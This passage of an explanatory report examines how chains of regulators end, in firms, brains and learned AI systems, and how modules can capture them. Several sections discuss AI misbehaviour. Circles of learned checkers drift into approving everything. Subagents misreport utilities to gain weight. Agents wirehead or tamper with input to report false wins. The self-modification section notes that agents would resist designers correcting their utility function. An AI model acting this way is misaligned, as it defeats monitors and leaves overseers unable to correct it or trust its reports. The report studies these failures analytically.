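In a firm, the regress concerns supervision. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, start with teamwork, such as lifting heavy cargo into a truck. No one can tell from the total how much each person contributed, so each can slack while the others bear most of the loss. A monitor can watch them but can slack too.

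Their solution is to make the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps whatever remains after paying everyone else. Suppose closer supervision costs the monitor effort worth $20 and saves the team $50. A residual claimant gains $30 from it. A monitor on a fixed salary loses $20, and one who shares the savings equally with four others loses $10.

The monitor also needs the power to act. In an example from Essential Scholars (2023), some members of a professor's student groups continued to shirk. The group leaders could not dismiss them and had little reason to start a conflict with them. When monitoring works, workers may want it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition* cites Steven Cheung's example of Chinese boat pullers who agreed to hire a monitor to whip them.

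The monitor's right to the residual serves as the fixed rule here. Contracts define this right, and courts have to enforce it. The monitor can change methods freely, and the arrangement does not specify how work or influence should be divided. If one worker can do everything more cheaply, the monitor profits by dismissing the rest.

A meta-controller that trains on the whole system's reward is in a similar position. Training would discourage it from favouring a module that lowers that reward, which gives some protection against capture. But training would preserve balance among the modules only when balance improved the reward, so the meta-controller would also learn to abandon most of them whenever a few could earn the same reward with less computation.

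The decider's reward must also reflect the future effects of its decisions soon enough to influence how it decides. Alchian and Demsetz give a firm's monitor the right to sell the position, and a buyer would pay less for it if the firm's expected future profits had fallen. Training a controller only on immediate reward leaves out such future effects.

### Guards, voters and circles

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) takes up the Roman poet Juvenal's question about guards who can't be trusted. If every guard needs another guard, enforcement seems to require infinitely many guards. Hurwicz argues that real chains of guards are often finite and can end in several ways.

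Some regresses of deciders need no human guard at the end. A parking lot can have a device that slashes the tyres of any car leaving by the wrong exit. Drivers can't bribe it, but it will also slash the tyres of an ambulance that has to leave that way.

Other chains end with people Hurwicz calls intervenors, such as honest judges, who want the rules to work and have the power to enforce them. An honest judge presumably learned to be honest, so such a chain stops at a learned part that happens to behave well, and nobody has to guarantee that it will continue to do so.

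Voters can also end a chain of deciders. If police officers are corrupt and their elected supervisors do nothing, voters can remove the supervisors. The same officers guard the voters, so the chain forms a loop. The electoral system is fixed, and it determines who votes, when they vote and what happens to the losers, but not what counts as good policing.

Hurwicz gives a simpler circle of three guards, in which guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Only the assignment of who watches whom is fixed. He says the circle works if being watched makes a guard honest, but that condition assumes much of what a designer would want to establish.

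He also shows how a whole chain of supervisors can fail. Members of one agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors, so more levels of supervision only meant more people to pay. The scheme ended when unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks self-interest is enough to explain the sting, because the arrests advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

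### Watchers inside a mind

Marvin Minsky applies the idea to a single mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He divides a brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which senses and acts only on the A-brain. The B-brain might learn to notice when the A-brain keeps repeating itself and make it stop. It can do this without knowing the A-brain's goals, much as a management consultant can help a company without mastering its trade.

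Because of that ignorance, the B-brain may mistake the A-brain's adding of a long column of numbers for a pointless loop and interrupt it. Like a router, the B-brain can also be captured through the signals it reads, although Minsky doesn't discuss this. The B-brain can learn what to look for and how to respond, so only the wiring is fixed.

Minsky allows longer chains, in which a C-brain watches the B-brain and so on. In his account the chain can stop anywhere, because he does not claim that every watcher needs another. He worries more about loops, and warns that the whole system may become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely.

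He gives no model, but arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose each part responds to a change in the other with a change 1.2 times as large. A disturbance of size 1 grows to 1.44 after each part has responded once, and to about 6.2 after five such rounds. If each response is only 0.8 times as large, the disturbance shrinks to about 0.11 after five rounds. Learning could change these multipliers, so a stable loop could become unstable.

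### Four kinds of ending

These answers fall into four kinds, and each leaves something different outside the chain.

| How the chain ends | Example | What stays fixed | Does the fixed part specify balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed stop | A tyre-slashing exit, or an innate brain circuit | The condition and the response | It can |
| Convergence | Stacked optimisers | The loss and the top step size | Not necessarily |
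| A circle of mutual checks | Hurwicz's three guards | Who watches whom | No |
| Selection from outside | Elections, or competition between firms | How candidates are compared and replaced | Only if the comparison includes it |

A chain of deciders can therefore end without an unlearned rule that specifies balance, so the substantive reading is not logically necessary. It could still be right in practice if the alternatives to a fixed stop do not keep modules balanced.

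Convergence can fail because errors grow as they pass down the chain. If each level halves the error it receives from the level above, only about 0.1% of the original error remains after ten levels, but if each level enlarges the error by 20%, it becomes about six times as large. The chain can also converge to the wrong setting. For example, when training drives the balance coefficient to zero, the coefficient converges, but this switches the regulator off.

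A circle of checkers can instead fail through collusion. Suppose Hurwicz's treasure is worth $90. If guards 2 and 3 are honest, guard 1 can't profit by stealing alone. But all three could steal it together and take $30 each. A guard would then report the others only for a reward of more than $30, and someone outside the circle would have to pay it and verify the report.

Hurwicz disputes the claim by some economists that Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, need no enforcement. He argues that the definition considers only the strategies the rules allow, whereas real players can break the rules.

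A circle of learned checkers could become too lenient without communicating or intending to. Suppose each checker gives the part it watches an approval score from 0 to 1, and one optimiser trains them all to maximise the total score. Each checker can raise the total by being more lenient, so they all end up approving everything. Training each checker separately on an outside record of whether its approvals were correct would remove that incentive and give the circle a standard it could not produce itself.

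Shared blind spots can have the same effect even when the incentives are sound. If guard 1 steals, guard 2 should notice, and if guard 2 fails to act, guard 3 should notice that. Guard 1 is responsible for checking guard 3 but is the thief, so the circle provides only two useful checks. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the two guards learned from the same examples and always fail together.

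Selection from outside avoids these problems as long as the selector doesn't depend on the checkers. Fama and Jensen say that concentrating risk on residual claimants "has survival value" because it reduces the cost of monitoring contracts with everyone else. If so, competition can favour the arrangement even if nobody understands why it works. But selection acts on results, which can come too late.

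Suppose an imbalance grows by 5% per step, becomes detectable at a size of 0.1 and can't be reversed once it reaches 1. That leaves a window of about 47 steps in which to catch it. A test every 100 steps would miss that window more than half the time. In the run that Phan and colleagues logged, the router's entropy fell to zero in about 40 steps, so even fairly frequent tests might have run only after it reached zero.

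A late test does little harm if the system can recover, as many of the neglected experts did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The delay matters more when an expert no longer receives any inputs. A competitor can replace a failed firm, but there may be no other run to replace a failed training run. Engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint, though when DeepSeek did this, its loss spikes came back.

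Elections can deter misconduct before it causes harm, which selection among trained systems may not do. In Hurwicz's example, an official who has seen voters remove a corrupt predecessor may stay honest to avoid being removed too. A learned regulator that doesn't predict the effects of selection can respond only after those effects reach its training signal.

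## Learned gates and innate regulators in brains

Brains also depend on regulators that act in time. Groups of neurons compete as they learn, and their learning has a feedback loop much like a router's, but usually no group takes over. Some of what prevents this is innate, though keeping activity balanced is only one of several jobs that innate parts do in a brain.

### Learning that runs away

Neurons send each other electrical pulses across connections called synapses. In Hebbian learning, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. This makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse again. In *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*, Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017) describe two dangers of this feedback: activity can grow out of control, and all the neurons in a circuit can end up wired together,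 which would erase the differences between synapses that store what an animal has learned.

Neurons also have processes, known as homeostatic plasticity, that counteract such changes. Gina Turrigiano and colleagues reported the best-known one, synaptic scaling, in 1998. *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017) describes the classic experiment, which used neurons grown in a dish. When the researchers altered the chemical conditions, neurons that normally fire about five times a second changed their rate, but returned to about five within 24 hours.

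A neuron keeps its firing rate near a set point, its usual rate, by multiplying the strengths of all its incoming synapses by the same factor. This changes the neuron's overall activity but preserves the relative strengths it has learned. With a factor of 0.78, for example, synapses with strengths of 1.0 and 0.5 would become 0.78 and 0.39, so one would still be twice as strong as the other. Because each neuron adjusts its own synapses, there is no separate regulator that would need regulating.

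### A threshold that moves

The BCM rule, which Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro published in 1982, combines Hebbian learning and its regulator in two equations. Let $x$ be the activity arriving at a synapse, $w$ the synapse's strength and $y$ the activity of the receiving neuron. Udeigwe, Munro and Ermentrout (2017), in *Emergent Dynamical Properties of the BCM Learning Rule*, use this version:

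$$\tau_w \frac{dw}{dt} = x\,y\,(y - \theta), \qquad \tau_\theta \frac{d\theta}{dt} = y^2 - \theta$$

An active synapse strengthens when $y$ is above the threshold $\theta$ and weakens when $y$ is below it. The threshold follows a running average of $y^2$. The constants $\tau_w$ and $\tau_\theta$ set how slowly the synapse and the threshold change.

Suppose $x = 1$ and the threshold is fixed at 1. If $y$ is 1.2, the right-hand side of the first equation is $1.2 \times 0.2 = 0.24$, so the synapse strengthens, $y$ rises and the growth speeds up. If $y$ is 0.8, the synapse weakens until the neuron falls silent. A moving threshold prevents both outcomes. If $y$ stays near 1.2, $\theta$ climbs towards 1.44, and once it passes 1.2, the same activity weakens the synapse. The square matters because a threshold that followed $y$ itself could catch up with rising activity but not overtake it.

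The threshold moves throughout learning, while the update law stays fixed, as with the biases in DeepSeek's balancing method. But a fixed law doesn't guarantee stability. With a single synapse and $x = 1$, $y$ equals $w$, and both $y$ and $\theta$ are in equilibrium at 1. Let $u$ and $s$ be small departures of $y$ and $\theta$ from that point. They follow

$$\tau_w \frac{du}{dt} = u - s, \qquad \tau_\theta \frac{ds}{dt} = 2u - s$$

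These departures die out only if $\tau_\theta < \tau_w$, so the threshold must adjust faster than the synapse. With a constant input of strength $x$, the condition becomes $\tau_\theta < \tau_w / x^2$, so an input 1.5 times as strong requires a threshold that adjusts more than twice as fast.

Udeigwe and colleagues simulated a neuron that received two overlapping inputs in random alternation. When the ratio $\tau_\theta/\tau_w$ was 0.25, the neuron settled into responding strongly to one input and hardly at all to the other. At a ratio of 1.7, its responses oscillated, although it still favoured one input. At 2.5, it fired in sharp bursts and no longer distinguished between them. In another simulation, with one input 1.5 times as strong as the other, the equilibrium was already unstable at a ratio of 0.8.

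### How fast the check must act

The regulators biologists have measured seem far too slow to meet this condition. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* notes that even "rapid" synaptic scaling appears only after neurons have been completely silent for four hours.

| Process | Typical timescale |
|---|---|
| Hebbian changes in experiments | Seconds to minutes |
| Feedback needed to keep simulated networks stable | Seconds to minutes |
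| Most homeostatic plasticity in experiments | Hours to days |

Zenke and colleagues conclude that a stabilising process must act about as fast as Hebbian learning, or faster. They illustrate this with a controller that moves a cart to balance a rod upright on it. The controller reacts to a running average of the rod's angle and speed. Averaging over 10 milliseconds keeps the rod up, 200 milliseconds makes it swing back and forth, and 300 milliseconds makes the system unstable.

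They also show a simulated network of 25,000 neurons with two kinds of regulator. One was a moving threshold with a timescale of three minutes. The other was synaptic scaling that measured firing rates over ten seconds but took about an hour to change the synapses. In both cases, activity grew out of control within 10 to 20 seconds after learning began.

The exact limit depends on the model. Zenke and Gerstner think published estimates could be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but probably not 100, which still leaves a wide gap between minutes and days.

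One possible explanation for how brains remain stable is that Hebbian learning is slower in a living brain than in the tissue slices researchers use to measure it. Zenke and colleagues find this plausible for parts of the cortex but less so for the hippocampus, which has to store new events quickly. Alternatively, brains may have fast stabilising processes that biologists haven't clearly identified. Candidates include inhibition from other neurons and a weakening of a neuron's other synapses when it fires strongly. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) still reports considerable gaps in what researchers know about the timescales on which these mechanisms interact.

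Speeding up the known regulator would cause a different problem, because neurons carry information by departing from their average firing rate. Zenke and Gerstner give the example of a regulator that acts within two seconds. A signal lasting half a second would get through, but the regulator would suppress one lasting more than five seconds.

They simulated a neuron with 40 inputs whose activity rose and fell and 400 that stayed constant. With a threshold that adjusted over an hour, all the synapses grew to their limits. With one that adjusted over ten seconds, activity stayed under control, but the varying inputs ended up with weaker synapses than the constant ones. The faster regulator kept the neuron stable by making it less sensitive to the inputs that carried information.

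The proposed solution is a permitted range of activity. One fast process weakens synapses when activity is too high, another, which is hypothetical, strengthens them when it is too low, and Hebbian learning operates freely in between. A balancing rule for experts could similarly set a minimum and a maximum load instead of an equal share for each, so that experts could specialise within those limits.

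### A gate that learns

Homeostatic plasticity keeps a neuron's activity within bounds but doesn't select which information a brain should use. In one influential theory, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, make that selection for working memory. *Banishing the Homunculus* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2006) describes a computer model in which the basal ganglia act as a gate. The title refers to the little person, or homunculus, that theories of self-control often seem to need inside the head.

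They explain the gate with a task in which a person sees a series of numbers and letters. After a 1, the person should press the right-hand key whenever an X immediately follows an A. After a 2, the person should press it whenever a Y immediately follows a B. The person therefore has to remember the latest number while repeatedly replacing the letter held in memory and ignoring distractors such as C.

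In the model, small groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, called stripes, hold these items separately. By default, the output of the basal ganglia blocks updates. When "Go" neurons for a stripe fire, they lift the block, and that stripe stores the current item. "NoGo" neurons oppose this, so the stripe keeps what it already holds. The gate opens for one stripe when a 1 appears, stays closed for a C, and opens for a different stripe when an A appears.

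The gate learns from dopamine, a chemical signal that rises when things go better than expected and falls when they go worse. A rise strengthens the Go response, and a dip strengthens the NoGo response. Storing the 1 leads to reward only later, when an A and an X appear, but dopamine neurons learn to fire at early signs of a coming reward. So the signal can arrive while the 1 is still visible and reinforce the decision to store it. Hazy and colleagues report that the model learned the task by trial and error.

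Tests on people support one part of this account, that dopamine trains Go and NoGo responses. As the researchers predicted, patients with Parkinson's disease, which lowers dopamine, learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones when off their medication, and medication reversed this. Healthy people of the same age showed no such difference. These results don't show that the gate can organise working memory unaided. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024) describes a more recent model that uses reinforcement learning to adjust how the gate stores items, which raised the model's effective capacity.

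### Where the regress has gone

The model has no inner controller preset to open the gate at the right time. But something still has to train the gate, and Hazy and colleagues say that the model relies on built-in constraints as well as experience. The dopamine signal trains the gate, but the dopamine neurons also have to learn their predictions. They learn them from reward, which the researchers specify and the model does not learn.

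The reward depends on correct answers, not on how evenly the stripes share the work. A separate fixed rule typically allows no more than 15% to 25% of the units in a layer to be active at once, but it doesn't require different units to take turns. Both the goal and the activity limit are unlearned, and neither specifies balance among the parts that the gate controls.

In an animal, evolution has to supply the reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which he estimates at more than 90% of the human brain's volume, includes the cortex and most of the basal ganglia. It starts with innate learning rules but almost no useful content. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and the circuits that generate reward. According to *New version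 of intro to brain like AGI safety*, a summary of his revised series, all human motivation, including concern for others, ultimately comes from these circuits.

One of his reasons concerns how a genome could build an instinct, such as a mouse's instinct to run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which may be a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, so it can't wire them to an escape response. An innate detector elsewhere in the brain avoids this problem. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals process vision both in the cortex and in an older brainstem structure. The division also explains how similar learning machinery can lead squirrels to bury nuts and humans to seek status, since different rewards train it.

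*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers anatomical support for the division between learned and innate systems. Atlases of the mouse brain show that the cortex and other learning regions repeat a fairly small set of cell types many times, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more types. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning system can grow by adding copies, whereas each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Their review is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and a variety of cell types doesn't prove that a region's functions are innate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also endorses this division, though its author had already proposed a related idea in 2016.

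The boundary between the learning and steering subsystems is not entirely sharp. Chen and Macosko point out that the steering subsystem changes too, as puberty, body fat and social rank alter the strength of different drives. They compare this to updating a program's variables, which would make it another case of values changing under a fixed law. One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from how the cortex is organised rather than from the steering subsystem. Byrnes replied that signals from the cortex do feed into the reward calculation, and that assigning the connecting circuits to one subsystem or the other is somewhat arbitrary. If so, the learning subsystem can influence the reward that trains it, which is a possible route to capture.

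Under this division, two of the brain's unlearned regulators also have different roles. Innate reward circuits determine what counts as success, while homeostatic rules, which also operate within the learning regions, keep neurons' activity from getting too low or too high. Neither functions to give competing habits or plans equal influence.

### Addiction as a case of capture

An innate reward can also become outdated. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants' timing shifts but the caribou's does not. Addictive drugs interfere more directly by raising dopamine themselves.

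In 2004, A. David Redish proposed a model of how this could distort learning. *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* gives the ordinary prediction error, before any effect of a drug, as

$$\delta_t = \gamma^d\,[R_t + V_t] - V_{t-1}$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward, $V_t$ and $V_{t-1}$ are the learned values of the current and previous situations, and $\gamma^d$ discounts a reward that arrives after a delay $d$. A positive error raises $V_{t-1}$, and learning stops when the error reaches zero.

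Suppose a reward is worth 10, comes without delay and leads to nothing further. The learned value of the situation that precedes it rises to 10 and stays there. Suppose a drug is also worth 10 but causes a dopamine surge of 2 that no prediction can cancel. If each use moves the value by a tenth of the prediction error, the value keeps rising by 0.2 per use after it reaches 10. It reaches 15 after 25 more uses and 20 after 50, although the drug is still worth 10. A gate trained on these errors would come to favour the drug over better alternatives.

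The dopamine response normally moves from a reward to the cue that predicts it, but *Disordered gambling* cites measurements in animals taking cocaine in which dopamine neurons responded to both the cue and the drug, as Redish's model predicts. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) extends the idea to a hierarchy of controllers. In their model, the drug distorts the signals that pass down the hierarchy, so low-level habits favour it even when its value at the top stays low. This could explain why people keep taking a drug they sincerely want to give up.

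But tests of Redish's hypothesis in humans have been equivocal, according to *Disordered gambling*. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes prediction errors in addiction as blunted, which is hard to reconcile with a surge that never goes away. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* argues that the model must also account for motivation to explain relapse after months or years without the drug. In *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, the person's judgement itself shifts for a time towards the view that the drug is worth taking, so the conflict isn't simply between a corrupted habit and sound judgement.

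Even if Redish is right, it isn't obvious that addiction is capture, because a drug is not a module. The best candidate for the module that captures the gate is the learned habit of seeking the drug. The habit leads to a dopamine surge, which trains the gate to select the habit again. This meets the definition of capture because the gate comes to favour the habit, the habit helps cause that change, and the change isn't explained by the habit serving the person better. But it depends on a chemical from outside. If the same habit led to a harmless substitute with no effect on dopamine, the gate should gradually stop favouring it.

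Compulsive gambling would resemble capture within a trained system more closely, because it involves no drug. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that unpredictable rewards might act somewhat like a drug, since the prediction error never settles at zero. This uncertainty may keep a gambler's dopamine responses active, but in Redish's model it would not make the value of gambling grow without limit. If a bet pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, its learned value settles around 5, and the errors of +5 and −5 cancel out on average.

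## Bargaining rules among subagents, and agents that can rewrite them

The brain's innate regulators don't appear to guarantee lasting influence to any competing habit or plan, though in theory a fixed rule could. Some theorists treat an agent as a group of subagents with different preferences and look for a rule that combines those preferences into one choice. A rule that protected each subagent's share of influence would be the kind of stopping point that the substantive reading of the regress argument requires.

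### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

The simplest way to combine preferences is to add up the subagents' utilities, which are numbers that measure how well an outcome satisfies each of them. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant favours multiplying them. Garrabrant (2022) uses the name "geometric rationality" for a family of methods that do this, and explains the mathematics in *The Geometric Expectation*. If subagent $i$ has utility $u_i$ and weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to one, the agent picks the option with the highest value of

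$$\prod_i u_i^{w_i}$$

The same option maximises $\sum_i w_i \log u_i$, because a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it does. With equal weights, this is the bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950, provided that each $u_i$ measures what a subagent gains over its fallback point (what it would get if the subagents failed to agree).

Suppose subagents A and B divide one unit of computing time. A's utility equals its share $x$, and B gains three times as much from the same amount of time, so its utility is $3(1-x)$. The sum of their utilities is $3 - 2x$, which is highest when A gets nothing. The equal-weight product of their utilities is $\sqrt{3x(1-x)}$, which is highest when each gets half the time.

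The factor of three doesn't change which division is chosen, because it multiplies the product by the same amount for every possible division. So Nash bargaining doesn't require a common scale for comparing subagents' utilities, and a subagent gains nothing by multiplying its reported utility by a thousand.

The product also has a built-in check. The derivative of $w_i \log u_i$ with respect to $u_i$ is

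$$\frac{w_i}{u_i}$$

so a subagent's claim on each further unit of utility grows as its utility shrinks. If A's share has fallen to 0.1, its claim is $0.5/0.1 = 5$. B's utility is then 2.7, and its claim is about 0.19. Extra computing time gives B three times as much utility as it gives A, which raises B's claim on the time itself to about 0.56, still only a ninth of A's. This is the reverse of what happens in a learned router, where an expert with little weight gets weaker updates and falls further behind.

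If the two utilities are comparable, protecting A reduces the total, since an equal split yields 2 and giving everything to B would yield 3.

### The coin-flip objection

Now suppose the unit is indivisible, such as sole control of a robot for an hour. Giving it to either subagent leaves the other with nothing, so the product is zero. If the agent tosses a coin, A's expected utility is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, and the product is about 0.87. The rule therefore prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. (The order of calculation matters here. The agent must first work out each subagent's expected utility and only then multiply.)

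This conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, because an agent that obeys them never prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes. Garrabrant accepts the conflict, and titled one post in his series *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. Critics cite a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Roughly, if a group obeys those axioms and respects preferences that all its members share, it must act as if it maximised a weighted sum of their utilities. On this view, the product is a reasonable rule for dividing things fairly, but it doesn't give the group preferences in the ordinary sense.

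Once the coin has landed in A's favour, B expects nothing and the product is zero again, so applying the rule again would lead to another toss. To get anything done, the agent has to stick to the first result instead of reapplying the rule.

### Capture under a fixed combining rule

Fixing the formula doesn't fix the numbers that go into it. The table shows how B's share of divisible computing time depends on them.

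| What differs from the original example | B's share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| B's weight is 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 80% |
| B's utility rises only with the square root of its share, and B reports this honestly | 33% |
| The same, but B reports that its utility rises in proportion to its share | 50% |
| B's fallback is the utility it would get from 30% of the unit | 65% |
| B splits into two subagents, and all three members get equal weight | 67% |

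Exaggerating the scale of a utility doesn't change the split, but misreporting its shape does. In the third row, B gains less and less as its share grows, so maximising the product gives A the larger share. B can get back to half by hiding its diminishing gains. In a trained system, the "report" might be a network's estimate of how valuable an outcome is for B, which training could distort.

The fallback point is harder to protect because it depends on what would happen without an agreement, which never occurs. B's extra 15 percentage points reflect a real bargaining advantage if B could get 30% of the time on its own, but they are capture if it only appears able to.

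Readers of *The Geometric Expectation* raised the related problem that utilities can be negative, and the product then makes little sense. One reply was to add a constant to every utility, but another reader pointed out that the answer depends on the constant. In the example, adding 1 to A's utility turns the product into $\sqrt{3(1+x)(1-x)}$, which is highest when A gets nothing. A loses its protection because its utility is no longer zero when its share is zero.

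Splitting works because the rule counts members. With nine copies of B and one A, all equally weighted, A's share would fall to a tenth. A designer could restore the balance between A and B by dividing B's original weight equally among its copies. But the system would then need a way to recognise that two subagents were once one, and in a neural network the boundaries between subagents may already be unclear.

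The weights are the most direct route, especially if training sets them. Suppose the system adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on the same objective, $\sum_i w_i \log u_i$, and passes each subagent's score through a softmax to obtain its weight. The score of subagent $i$ then rises at the rate

$$w_i(\log u_i - \bar L)$$

where $\bar L$ is the weighted average of the logarithms. This has the same form as the equation for a router's scores. At equal weights, A's utility is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, so B gains weight, which increases its share and therefore its utility, until it has everything. If B starts with a weight below 0.25, A takes over instead. The factor of three, which had no effect while the weights were fixed, now determines where that boundary lies.

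Training the weights on some outside measure of success might prevent this, but the designer would then have to choose the measure and keep the subagents from influencing it. With or without such a measure, learning the weights restarts the regress, because the learning process itself needs a regulator.

### Whether an agent would keep its own rule

An agent that can change its own code could also change the combining rule. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this holds.

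In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Utility per step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later steps. The researchers compare three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Behaviour it predicts after a change | What it does |
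|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever one it will have by then | Either its present policy or the new one | Adopts a utility function that is always 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present policy, as if nothing had changed | Has no reason to avoid harmful changes |
| Realistic | The present one | The new policy | Makes only changes that do no harm by its present standard |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets the agent set its own utility to 1 forever. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so the highest possible total is 10, and honest play earns 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. The hedonistic agent exploits the bug because 10 is more than 6. The realistic agent predicts that its altered self would stop trying to win and might earn only 0.1 per step by its current utility function, for a total of 1, so it leaves that function alone.

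Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one best policy involves no self-modification. Everitt and colleagues prove that every best policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, at least in the situations the agent reaches.

A realistic agent whose utility function was the equal-weight product would therefore refuse to shift the weights to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, because it would judge the resulting division by the old product, which would fall from 0.87 to 0.52. This holds only if the agent applies the product to the utilities at each step. If it multiplies expected utilities, as in the coin toss, it isn't maximising the expectation of a single utility function, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also applies only to the preferences that select the action. If B controlled the system for even one step, B would judge a change in the weights by its own utility and could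 have good reason to make it.

The proof makes other strong assumptions. The agent starts with a perfect plan, knows the effects of every self-modification, and can make any modification at any time. The researchers point out that this last assumption overstates the danger, because real agents would have fewer options. Neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utilities can depend on which modifications it has made. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, because that changes the agent's input, not its utility function.

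The model covers only changes the agent chooses, which is a bigger gap for trained systems. Everitt and colleagues count an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as following a single policy, even though its behaviour changes as it learns. If gradient descent alters the weights of A and B from outside, the agent's preference for the old weights may make no difference.

The same stability is a drawback if the rule was wrong to begin with, because the agent would protect badly chosen bargaining weights as firmly as good ones. The researchers acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct its utility function. If that function was supposed to improve as the agent learned about human values, the agent might modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

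### Changing the rules only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a system that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites. The initial program has a problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and a utility function. It generates pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof, and looks for a proof that

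$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The rewrite runs only then. The right-hand side already accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes must be worth more than waiting for any of them. Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is globally optimal in this limited sense, provided the axioms are consistent.

The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small amount of time the change takes.

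Anyone who accepts the regress argument will ask what checks the new proof searcher, and the one after that. Schmidhuber answers that the first proof must account for all later changes the first change makes possible, so that all the meta-levels are "collapsed into one". The machine therefore needs an initial rule, but not a permanent one. It may replace even its utility function, as long as it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard.

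This protects the goal but not the means of reaching it. If the utility function includes equal influence for A and B, a rewrite that favours B must gain enough utility elsewhere to outweigh the lost balance. But if the designer added the balancing rule only because it seemed to improve results, the machine may delete the rule as soon as it can prove that it does better without it.

The machine has to pass up any improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and in some environments the machine could never prove that any rewrite was useful. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about an improvement either if no proof of its usefulness exists, but engineers regularly adopt changes after testing them, without proving anything. Most of the designs described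 so far in this report came about that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised another difficulty in 2013. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs may therefore be unable to justify trusting a successor that uses the same proof system.

For uncertain environments, Schmidhuber would add the axioms of probability theory so that the machine could prove statements about expected utility. But if its assumptions about the environment are wrong, the machine can still accept a harmful rewrite on the basis of a valid proof.

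### Parasites and a protected layer

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, approaches the regress through learning. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), he asks how a system made of many parts can use feedback about its overall performance to improve each part.

One of his examples comes from John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s and consisted of many small rules that paid each other in a virtual currency. A rule with more credit had more influence over what the system did. Under a scheme called the bucket brigade, a rule that produced a good result received a reward and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. This was supposed to build up credit along useful chains of rules. But parasitic rules appeared, which activated useful rules and collected the payment without contributing anything.

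If a useful rule earned 10 and passed back 5, a parasite that activated it would get that 5 even if the useful rule would have run anyway. This is a clear case of capture, and it happened even though the regulator, the payment scheme, was a fixed rule. Demski tells this as history and gives no measurements of how often it happened.

Some researchers responded by judging whole sets of rules by their total performance. That removes the payments a parasite could collect, though a useless rule can still survive in a successful set. Gradient descent was later a better way to pass credit back through a chain, but Demski argues that a problem remains when a system learns from the results of its own actions. The system can compare a prediction with what happened, but it can't work out from a reward of 3 alone whether another action would have earned 2 or 10.

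Many systems therefore learn to predict future reward and use the predictions to train their behaviour, much as dopamine signals train the gate in the model of working memory. Demski thinks this leads to two layers, an "incorruptible" one that makes predictions and one concerned with results, which must not influence the first. The predictive layer learns, but its goal is always accuracy.

He finds this unsatisfying, because a system with limited computing power should use practical concerns to decide which predictions are worth making. But once those concerns can affect the predictions, a part of the system might benefit from distorting the predictions, as the parasites distorted credit.

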